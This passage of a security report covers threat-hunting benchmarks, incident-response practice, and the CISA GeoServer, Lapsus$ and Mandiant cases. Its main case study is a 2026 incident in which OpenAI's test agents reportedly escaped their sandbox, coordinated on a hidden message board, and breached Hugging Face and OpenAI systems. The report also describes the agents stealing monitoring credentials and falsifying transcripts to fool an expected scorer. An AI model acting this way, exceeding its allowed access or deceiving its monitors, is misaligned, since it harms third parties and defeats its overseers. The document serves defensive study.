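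The earlier *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) recorded activity in a controlled Microsoft cloud system and produced 7,542 questions covering 57 tables of logs. Each question gave the model one known fact about an attack and asked it to find another by following the evidence between them. This resembles an analyst's work after an alert, when they have one suspicious account or address and need to find out what else the intruder accessed. The best model earned a reward of 0.606.

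Models did much worse when they had to find the attack themselves. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave them raw Windows logs containing traces of 106 real attack procedures and let them search with database queries. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for each type of attacker behaviour, and none did. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a run with 11 models and more than 880 attempts, in which none passed either.

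A model that flags 3.8% of malicious events could detect a much larger share of intruders, because one flagged event may be enough to start an investigation. If the model has an independent 3.8% chance of flagging each event, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one in an intrusion that leaves 100 malicious events, and a 32% chance in one that leaves ten. The real figures are likely to be lower, because a model that does not recognise a method will probably miss every event that the method produces. The number of false alarms also matters, since a model that flagged every event would find every intruder but would not help analysts decide which events to investigate.

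The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI tools for security teams and so has a commercial reason to show that models fail without extra software around them. SecurityBrief US quotes Simbian's claim that it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems with techniques such as adding this software. That figure is hard to compare with the 3.8%, because accuracy can be high when nearly all events are harmless. In the earlier example, a program that labelled all ten million events harmless would be 99.9999% accurate without finding any intruders.

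Models may be more useful in the later steps of a hunt. If a model could dismiss 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and keep nine of the ten real ones, analysts would have 109 results to check. Models can also help write the permanent alert. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turned written reports about attacks into draft detection rules with 92% precision and 98% recall, and most of the drafts ran as working queries. The survey also reports that models assisting with threat intelligence give contradictory answers and drift off task. Engineers should therefore test each draft on old logs before relying on it, as they would with a rule written by a person.

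## Records of real intrusions and of the response to them

When a threat hunt or an alert reveals an intruder, responders have to act before they know how far the intruder has got. Accounts of intrusions show how organisations cope with real attackers rather than hired red teams, but they cover only cases that someone noticed and agreed to describe.

### Who watches and who decides

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the previous version of its incident response guide in 2012, most incidents were narrow in scope and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) updates the guide for incidents that often take weeks or months to clear up. It covers mainly roles and decisions, and leaves out detailed methods because they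 change too often for a static publication.

Monitoring should run at all times and cover networks, computers, buildings, staff and outside suppliers. Software filters events down to a number that people can read. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC) then judges whether an alert is real, and incident handlers collect evidence and limit the damage. Senior leaders may reserve the most drastic decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves. Nelson and colleagues suggest naming one person to lead the response to each incident. They also advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, since a minor infection reported first should not delay work on a theft reported later.

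Suppose that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an alert shows a researcher's account sending data from the weight storage to an unfamiliar server. The analyst on duty checks the job schedule and finds no planned transfer. He blocks the connection, suspends the account and ends its open login sessions, because changing the password alone may leave the intruder logged in. He then isolates the researcher's laptop from the network and phones the incident lead.

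At 100 megabits a second, a 62.5 GB copy of the model takes 83 minutes to transfer. If the transfer begins at 2:10 and the analyst cuts the connection at 2:20, the thief has about an eighth of the copy, but the transfer will have finished if the analyst must wait for permission from an executive who doesn't answer her phone until 3:40.

### Which actions to authorise in advance

Nelson and colleagues say that a company's policy should state who may disconnect or shut down its equipment. Software can take some actions automatically, such as quarantining malicious programs or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, but incident handlers should always be able to act manually too.

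A company can work out which actions to authorise by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false one and *L* the loss that the action would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The table applies this to a theft that would cost the company $100 million. All the costs are invented for illustration.

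| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Act if the chance of a real theft exceeds | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | $1,000 | 0.001% | Software |
| Cut the weight storage's outgoing connection | $50,000 | 0.05% | Analyst on watch |
| Stop a training run | $5 million | 5% | Incident lead and an executive |
| Rebuild the company's login system | $20 million | 17% | Senior leadership |

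On these figures, the analyst should cut the outgoing connection even if 99 in 100 such alarms are false. Staff might object to the interruptions and press for a less sensitive alarm, so the company should also make false alarms less disruptive, for example by giving urgent work a separate connection. An attacker who learns what triggers automatic actions could also use them to disrupt the company or lock out its responders.

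Quick action can also warn an intruder who still has other ways in. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring normal operations quickly and watching the attacker to learn more. Some organisations divert an attacker into an isolated system to observe him, but the delay is dangerous because he may gain more access. If an attacker is already copying out model weights, responders at an AI company should cut the connection at once. If they have found only a suspicious program on a laptop, they may have time to look for the intruder's other accounts before they reveal that they have seen him.

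Once responders know which accounts and machines are affected, they block the intruder's access, fix the flaws the intruder used and restore the systems from clean copies. Nelson and colleagues say responders may also need to replace the hardware if the attacker is highly sophisticated and some of the attacker's methods remain unknown.

### Evidence and the change of shift

Responders should record what they find and do, in a paper logbook, on video or through automatic logging. Only authorised staff should have access to the records, which may describe unrepaired flaws or name employees under suspicion. Responders should also preserve the original data and be able to show where it came from. Nelson and colleagues accept that not every incident needs a formal record of who has handled each piece of evidence, since most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. But a suspected theft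 by an employee might, so an AI company should keep such a record from the first hour.

In the Sunday example, responders should copy the laptop's memory before anyone switches it off, because a running program may leave no other trace. They should also save the relevant logs before the system overwrites them.

For each open incident, Nelson and colleagues recommend tracking a summary, the signs of intrusion, the status and expected completion time of every action, and the next steps. An incoming shift needs the same information. For example, a night analyst might find that a compromised account had used two other machines, but check only one of them before his shift ends. If he leaves the second out of his notes, the day shift may assume that he has cleared it. The notes should also record when each emergency measure expires, so that nobody lifts a block early or leaves a temporary exception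 in place for months.

Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, or slightly more with a half-hour handover overlap between shifts. A long incident needs many more people. Keeping four extra responders on duty at all hours would take about 20, while the smallest team RAND allows at SL3 has 24 people for all its security work.

Few companies would employ that many people just in case, so contracted responders make sense for emergencies. They can also cover nights. Nelson and colleagues point out that an outside provider may notice an attack sooner because it can compare events across its customers. But providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so a dishonest employee or an intruder at the provider endangers every customer. The contract should specify whether the provider may act without asking, for instance by switching off a service immediately.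 An AI company could let a contractor monitor and isolate office laptops while its own staff monitor the weight storage.

### An alert that nobody saw for sixteen days

In September 2025, CISA published an account of a 2024 intrusion at a large US federal agency. The attackers entered through GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and geographic data.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
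| 30 June | A critical flaw in GeoServer became public |
| 11 July | The intruders used it to enter one of the agency's servers |
| 15 July | Endpoint software detected one of their tools on that server, but staff did not see the alert; CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use |
| 24 July | The intruders entered a second server through the same flaw |
| 31 July | Alerts from a database server led the SOC to isolate it and investigate |
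| 1 August | The agency examined the affected systems remotely and used its endpoint software to contain the intrusion |

The dwell time was 20 days, but it would have been four if staff had acted on the alert of 15 July. In the 16 extra days, the intruders scanned the agency's network and entered the second server. The agency had software that could have revealed the intrusion early, but nobody to read its alerts continuously. The intruders also moved through a web server that had no endpoint software.

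RAND's SL3 requires critical updates to be installed on production systems within seven days. If a fix was available when the flaw became public, an agency following that rule would have fixed the flaw by 7 July, four days before the intruders used it. Under SL1, which allows two weeks, the first server could still have been vulnerable when they arrived. The agency was within the government's own deadline when the intruders entered the second server, because that deadline ran from the day CISA added the flaw to its list.

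The agency had not tested its response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency could not give CISA remote access to its central log system, so CISA initially could not review all the logs. CISA also had to wait for the agency's change-approval board before installing its own endpoint software. CISA does not say how many days this added. The agency had contained the intrusion before it asked for help, so the delays slowed the search for remaining intruders rather than the initial containment.

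A company could find such obstacles in an afternoon by talking its staff through an imaginary incident. A better test would be to ask its contracted responders to log in on a Sunday and read last month's records. An AI company especially should do this, because the controls that protect its weights from outsiders will also keep out the responders it hires.

CISA did not name the attackers. They relied heavily on publicly available tools and guessed passwords by brute force, methods any syndicate could use.

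### How Lapsus$ got into large companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) examines criminals who broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in the UK and Brazil, and some were teenagers. Its size fits RAND's OC3 class, but it often took what it could and moved quickly to another target, which is closer to OC2. The Board also studied related groups because experts could not always tell which group carried out an attack.

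Many of the attacks began with the groups getting hold of someone's login. They bought stolen passwords from criminals who specialise in selling access, or telephoned help desks and pretended to be employees who needed a reset. Companies guard against stolen passwords with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, often a code sent to the employee's phone. Lapsus$ intercepted these codes by taking over the accounts of staff at phone companies and moving the victim's number to its own SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number.

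With another form of MFA, the employee approves each login on a phone. The attackers sent one request after another, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. They also tried to recruit insiders. Lapsus$ publicly offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week to move phone numbers for it. The $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation could pay for 50 weeks at that rate.

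Attackers also got in through suppliers. In January 2022, one of the groups took over the computer of a contractor who handled customer support for a company that serves other businesses. The Board does not name the company in its text but cites the account published by Okta, which runs login systems. The attackers were after Okta's customers and had to go through two companies to reach them. An AI company's red team would not find a weakness at its supplier's contractor unless the team had permission to attack there.

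Once inside, the attackers searched internal documents and chat systems for ways to gain more access. They found administrator passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud access keys in chat messages and powerful credentials in a script on a shared drive. A login with any of these would look normal in the records. One security company estimated that 40–60% of Lapsus$'s intrusions involved exploiting the system that manages accounts on Windows networks.

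Researchers saw no zero-days in these attacks. The software flaws the groups used to get in were well known and had fixes available. Nevo expects OC3 attackers to begin having zero-days, but a company that prepares mainly for zero-days could still be breached through a phone call to its help desk.

### Which defences held

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies with several mature layers of defence withstood these groups best. Those that used app-based or physical-token MFA did especially well, as did those that quickly detected suspicious account activity. Companies that followed their response procedures suffered much less damage.

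The finding about apps needs care, because an app that only asks the employee to tap "yes" is vulnerable to the repeated requests the attackers sent. After an attack, one company stopped using text-message codes and allowed only methods that required the employee to enter a code shown on the screen or use a hardware device. The Board also recommends MFA that resists fraudulent websites, so that nothing an employee gives a fake login page will work on the real one.

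Lapsus$ also interfered with its victims' response. Its members joined the response channels and watched, and once they took over a shared screen and deleted systems while the staff looked on. The most effective companies moved their discussions to a separate system that the intruders could not reach. An AI company needs to set up such a system beforehand, with accounts that don't depend on its normal login system, and its red team should try to get into the responders' conversation.

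Related groups threatened individual responders. Some published the responders' personal details, and others made false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes. A company with only five people on the night watch might struggle to keep it running if two of them had to move their families.

Some victims had to update their inventories before they could decide which systems were safe to switch off. Another victim, identified in the Board's sources as Uber, disabled tools that the attackers might control and locked its code against changes. An AI company could prepare to lock its training code in the same way, and should know in advance what stopping a training run would cost.

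The Board based its conclusions on interviews and written answers from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, and on about 130 public sources. It chose victims to approach from those that had already disclosed an attack, and some declined. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, although the US administration had recommended that Congress give it limited power to do so. The Board did not count how many companies with each defence were attacked and how many of those attacks failed. Its account of how the attackers got in is therefore better supported than its ranking of the defences, since a single well-described intrusion is enough to show that a method can work.

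The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts said that some victims had paid. Victims that pay have a reason not to disclose it.

### How much data the attackers took

The Board's list of thefts shows that criminals can move files as large as a model's weights. It combines press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures, so some figures are more reliable than others.

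| Victim | Reported theft | Compared with a 62.5 GB copy of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 37 GB of source code from more than 250 projects | 0.6 times |
| Technology company | 190 GB of source code | 3 times |
| Games company | 750 GB of source code and tools | 12 times |
| Technology company | 1 TB claimed, of which the attackers released about 150 GB | 16 times, or 2.4 times for the released part |
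| Non-US government agency | 50 TB stolen and deleted | 800 times |

The Board also lists a theft of more than 10 petabytes, or 10,000 TB, from a telecommunications company. That would take about three months at a steady 10 gigabits a second, so the figure is doubtful. The thefts in the middle of the table are much easier to believe, especially those in which the attackers published the files. These victims may not have had the strict output limits that RAND recommends for weights. The record therefore shows that large size alone does not protect a file, but it doesn't show whether the limits work.

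The press reports cited by the Board identify the company in the 1 TB claim as Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use for training. The attackers first threatened to publish Nvidia's data unless it removed a limit on using its products to mine cryptocurrency. When that failed, they offered to sell a way round the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. They had also taken two of the certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software, and criminals later used them to sign malicious programs. A breach at a supplier could therefore harm an AI company even if the intruders never tried to enter the company's own network.

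The attackers' love of publicity also helped at least one victim. They announced their access while they were still taking data, and the company cut them off. A thief who wanted to use a model or sell it quietly would have no reason to announce the break-in.

### What Mandiant's cases show about detection time

Individual cases show how a response can go wrong, but not how long intruders usually remain hidden. The best-known figures on this come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025. It reports that the median time intruders went undetected (dwell time) rose from 11 days to 14.

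Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in edge devices, machines such as routers that connect a company's network to the outside and usually lack the standard monitoring. The median could therefore have risen because Mandiant took on more long spying operations, even if every kind of intruder was caught as quickly as before. The long-term change is much larger, as a published summary of *M-Trends 2026* gives a median of 146 days for 2015.

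According to the same summary, 52% of victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 34% learned of it from an outside organisation. The remaining 14% may include victims who heard from the attackers, for example through a ransom note. The median dwell time was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outside organisation told them.

An AI company should not count on outsiders to warn it of an intrusion. Police or a security firm may find stolen customer records for sale, or notice that someone is using a company's server to attack others. But they might see no sign of a stolen model if the thief runs it on his own machines. The company would then have to detect the intrusion itself, as only about half of Mandiant's clients did.

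Attackers may also leave less time between a minor alert and a serious one. Some criminals break in and then pass the access to another group. The summary of *M-Trends 2026* says that this handover now takes 22 seconds on average, down from hours. If an analyst waits until morning to deal with common malware on a laptop, a more capable group could already have been using that laptop all night.

The attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which they did in 32% of the cases. That figure includes both zero-days and flaws that the victim could have fixed. The GeoServer intrusion, for example, would count even though the flaw had been public for 11 days. Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6%, so a red team that always starts with an email is testing a route that has become less common among Mandiant's clients.

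Those clients are organisations that learned of an intrusion, wanted outside help and could pay for it, so they are not a random sample of victims. A company that dealt with an attack in an hour may never have called Mandiant, which would make the typical dwell time look too long. Mandiant also sells the services that a worried reader might buy, but its cases are still useful evidence because it saw its clients' systems from the inside.

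Intrusions that nobody has discovered push the error the other way. Suppose victims eventually discover a share *d* of all intrusions. The median for all of them, including those never found, is then the time by which victims had found a share

0.5 / *d*

of the known cases. If *d* is 80%, that is the time by which they had found 62.5% of the known cases, which is longer than the published median. If victims discover fewer than half of all intrusions, the typical intruder is never found, however short the published median may be.

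How much a thief can steal in a dwell time of 14 days depends on how fast data can leave. Under RAND's example limit of 50 GB a month, a thief who started copying on the first day would have about 23 GB after two weeks, just over a third of a 62.5 GB copy of the model. Without a limit, he could spend 13 days finding the weights and copy all of them on the last day, before anyone noticed.

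## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Agents are models that plan their own steps and carry them out with software tools. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days, but by then they had administrator-level or similar access to several of its computing clusters. By comparison, half of the intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed hidden for at least two weeks. Although no government or criminal sent the agents, Hugging Face faced a skilled attacker that tried many approaches at once and worked through the weekend.

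The agents got in by combining access keys that people had left exposed on the internet with software flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives many of the times to the minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records what the victim knew on 16 July. All times below are in UTC.

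| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the defenders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | An alert fired at OpenAI while agents controlled an internal server that supplied them with software | OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the hacking test and let it continue |
| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the server | OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, and believed it had solved the problem |
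| Wednesday 8 July | The agents regained access to the internet | OpenAI was unaware |
| Saturday 11 July | The agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face at about 04:38 and ran their first command on its systems at 16:07 | OpenAI was unaware; Hugging Face had not yet shut them out |
| Sunday 12 July | The agents gained deep access to several clusters | No change |
| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out; their last recovered action was at 14:14 | Hugging Face knew of the intrusion but not who was behind it |
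| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI did not suspect its own agents |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wanted to know whether the intruders had reached its data |
| Sunday 19 July | OpenAI received a new alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 | OpenAI found that its agents were misbehaving on its own network, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
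| Monday 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | Both learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public knew |

The details for 13 July come from Hugging Face's later technical report, as relayed by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* and by the blogger Dubach.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were still active on OpenAI's network at that point. OpenAI read the disclosure thinking it might be a victim, and took three more days to find the connection.

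The connection came from an account at an outside storage service where the agents had kept stolen files. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. If Hugging Face had published the storage account's name on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it sooner, but publishing such clues also shows an attacker what the defenders have found.

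OpenAI was also lucky. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on its own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The alert would not have fired if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network.

### The warnings OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI had at least three chances to discover what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission and saw one using an improvised message board. The agents were using the software server to leave each other notes, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone.

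The alert of 27 June came the day after agents had taken administrator control of the server. Responders found that the agents were using it as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. Staff may have thought the activity was part of the test, since a test that asks agents to hack will set off alarms. A company that runs such tests needs a rule for telling an attack on the assigned target from an attack on the company.

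On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found unauthorised accounts and programs on it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But the agents regained internet access less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and later that day they had a new message board.

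The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of it in May. The information had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests. If it had, they could have treated the agents as a group that would look for another way to communicate, and searched for one before restarting.

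Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and staff investigated each one, so a lack of weekend staff did not cause the failures before the attack. OpenAI's alarms worked reasonably well in those weeks, but its staff had more trouble recognising what the alarms meant and passing that on.

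### The agents' message board as a missed clue

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a large and conspicuous operation. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 found the new message board. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, or over 500 an hour. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

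The agents divided up the work, asked each other for help and told each other when to wait. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Many of the messages were in readable English, though in capital letters, and they were stored on a server that OpenAI controlled. The June investigation had already raised the possibility that the agents were still communicating, and a threat hunter could have checked this by looking at what they were storing there.

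OpenAI also reran some of the agents' actions through auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI uses auto-review in a customer product but had not applied it to these tests. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those runs because it already knew they were bad. Its account of the experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, and if that rate were too high, staff could not use such a checker on tens of thousands of agents.

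### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out events in its security records that deserve attention. The company says that a correlation between several of these events revealed the intrusion. This resembles the threat hunter's method of requiring two suspicious signs at once.

The disclosure does not give the hour of the first alert, but its list of repairs includes a change so that a serious alarm now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". The need for that change suggests that some signals most likely appeared over the weekend but did not reach anyone quickly. The system may also have recognised the attack only on Monday.

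It is also hard to say how much the defenders shortened the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions on each day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Activity had roughly halved from Saturday's peak by Sunday, before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. A syndicate's agents might not have stopped, and the attack might then have been harder to contain on Monday morning.

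### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. From there they collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release.

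*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. They also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts or the software it distributes.

The intrusion involved moving much less data than a theft of model weights would. One of the larger files OpenAI describes, a private dataset, was 731 MB, and a 62.5 GB copy of a model would be about 85 times as large. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether defenders would notice a transfer of that size.

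The stolen credentials mattered more because a hostile group with working access to the messaging system could have watched the responders discuss their plans, as Lapsus$ did to its victims. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. The intruder wanted a few test files, but the rebuilding covered about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

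OpenAI's own cleanup took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another saved version in use and shut that down too. When the intruder is a model that the company runs itself, responders need an inventory of every copy of the model as well as every account.

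### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After containing the attack, Hugging Face gathered records of about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters to find out what the agents had done. The security company HiddenLayer notes that the records came from both Hugging Face's own logs and logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base.

Having the outside logs was lucky, because a careful criminal would have deleted them or used a server the victim could not examine. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, but 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, date from the two days before. Hugging Face could not have recorded most of that preparation itself.

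Reading the records by hand, at five minutes for each action, would have taken one person about 37 working weeks, and even one look at each cluster would have taken 13. Hugging Face instead gave more than 17,000 events to its own AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. It does not say how it checked the results, and a credential missing from the list could leave an intruder with a working key.

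### Why the investigators turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines.

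Using a downloaded model also protected the working credentials in the logs. All the data stayed inside Hugging Face, and not even Z.ai saw it. Sending the logs to an outside service during the intrusion would have given another company a copy.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says it is not arguing against safety filters on hosted models. A developer could also exempt verified responders from its filters, but a responder in the first hour of an attack may not have time to apply. A frontier company can use its own models without those filters. It would still need a copy on machines separate from the ones under attack, and in a case like OpenAI's it might hesitate to investigate with a model closely related to the attacking one.

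### Who could examine which evidence

No investigator had everything.

| Investigator | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and those from the agents' outside server | Did not know whose model was attacking until 20 July |
| OpenAI | Its server records and the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning | Was investigating its own failure |
| CrowdStrike | Material from OpenAI, whose key findings it helped to check | Worked for OpenAI's lawyers |
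| METR and Redwood | More than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Six days at OpenAI; did not examine detection or response |

Wijk and colleagues mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the later attack on its network, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their work is good evidence for what the agents did and why, but it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which matters most to other defenders. That account is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were further warnings.

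OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis and experiments. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set.

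Some of the evidence was also unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All were small, and in each an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records. Responders should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent cannot write to, such as the network's own logs.

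The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with its 17,600 actions, and OpenAI used automated help to review millions of its models' runs. When an attack is this large, people can check samples and investigate surprises, but they cannot read the whole record.

### Thirteen hours and the on-call responder

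The agents gained deep access to several clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server. Business Standard's sources estimated that a talented human would take a couple of weeks, but this is an informed guess because nobody has tried the same attack with people.

The comparison also makes the agents look somewhat faster than they were. They had spent more than three days on the internet before that first command, and there were hundreds of them. If all 700 had worked for the full 13 hours, they would have put in 9,100 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. The individual agents may not have been much faster than a skilled person at finding the right idea. But elapsed time is what matters to a defender, and by that measure the agents were much faster.

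If a company's responders work only on weekdays and an intruder runs a first command at 16:07 on Saturday, about 41 hours pass before the responders start work at 09:00 on Monday. A human attacker who needs two weeks would be about 12% of the way through, so the responders could still stop most of the intrusion. Agents that need 13 hours would have finished on Sunday morning, about 28 hours before the responders arrived.

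An on-call responder who starts work within half an hour loses at most 4% of the 13 hours. People can still interrupt an attack like this one if an alarm goes off early and wakes them. But the agents work too fast for companies to keep relying on delays such as leaving a weekend alert until Monday.

Stolen credentials leave responders less time. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted working credentials on their message board, where any agent could have used them. Disconnecting the first agent after that would have achieved little. Software that cancels a credential as soon as it appears in an unusual place would have helped more, although the agents had other flaws to try.

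OpenAI's alert of 19 July shows how an intrusion can worsen during a delay of a few hours. The alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. At 14:43 the agents stole further credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. At 15:59 they broke out of their container and took control of the machine beneath it, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders would probably have prevented all three steps if they had stopped the tests within two and a half hours of the alert. OpenAI's timeline does not show when a person first read the alert, so the delay may have been in noticing it, understanding it or getting permission to act.

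Hugging Face writes in its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Attackers can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence for defenders to read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. For a company guarding model weights, this is a reason to let software cut connections and suspend accounts immediately, and have people review the decisions afterwards.

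### How far one unusual case generalises

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many already had the correct answers and thought the scorer would reject them for cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A criminal syndicate would have had no use for details of the scorer, but with the same access it could have demanded a ransom or sold the credentials.

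They were also careless by a criminal's standards. Mexico Business News reports that they repeated finished tasks and often failed to hide their activity. A quieter group might have stayed longer than two and a half days, but it would have tried fewer routes and might not have got in so quickly. The case shows that defenders can catch a fast and noisy attacker, but not how they would do if the attacker were just as fast and harder to notice.

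A syndicate would need a comparable model and the computers to run it. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar ability soon. But it has some interest in presenting its models as powerful, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat such claims as marketing until someone independent confirmed them. The victim's records and the work of METR and Redwood have since confirmed much of what the agents did, but they do not show when criminals will be able to do the same.

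RAND's classes fit this attacker poorly. It used seven hundred agents for days, whereas an OC3 operation involves ten people working for months. OpenAI has not published what the agents' computing cost. If a syndicate can afford to run that many agents, the number of people in an operation becomes a poor measure of its strength.

Hugging Face is also a different kind of target from a system that stores model weights. Its business involves processing files that strangers upload, and the agents used this to get in. A frontier developer can keep its weights on machines that accept nothing from strangers. But the agents that compromised OpenAI's research network were already working there with credentials OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to get in through an upload. In that respect they were closer to the insiders RAND describes than to a criminal gang.

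Other companies can most easily apply the lessons from the familiar parts of the attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center described the techniques as mundane and said only the autonomy was new. Exposed access keys, an alert that staff explained away and a fix that closed only one of several routes also appeared in the Lapsus$ intrusions and in CISA's exercises. Companies can look for these weaknesses now, whether they expect people or AI agents to exploit them.

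## Controlled tests of attackers and defenders

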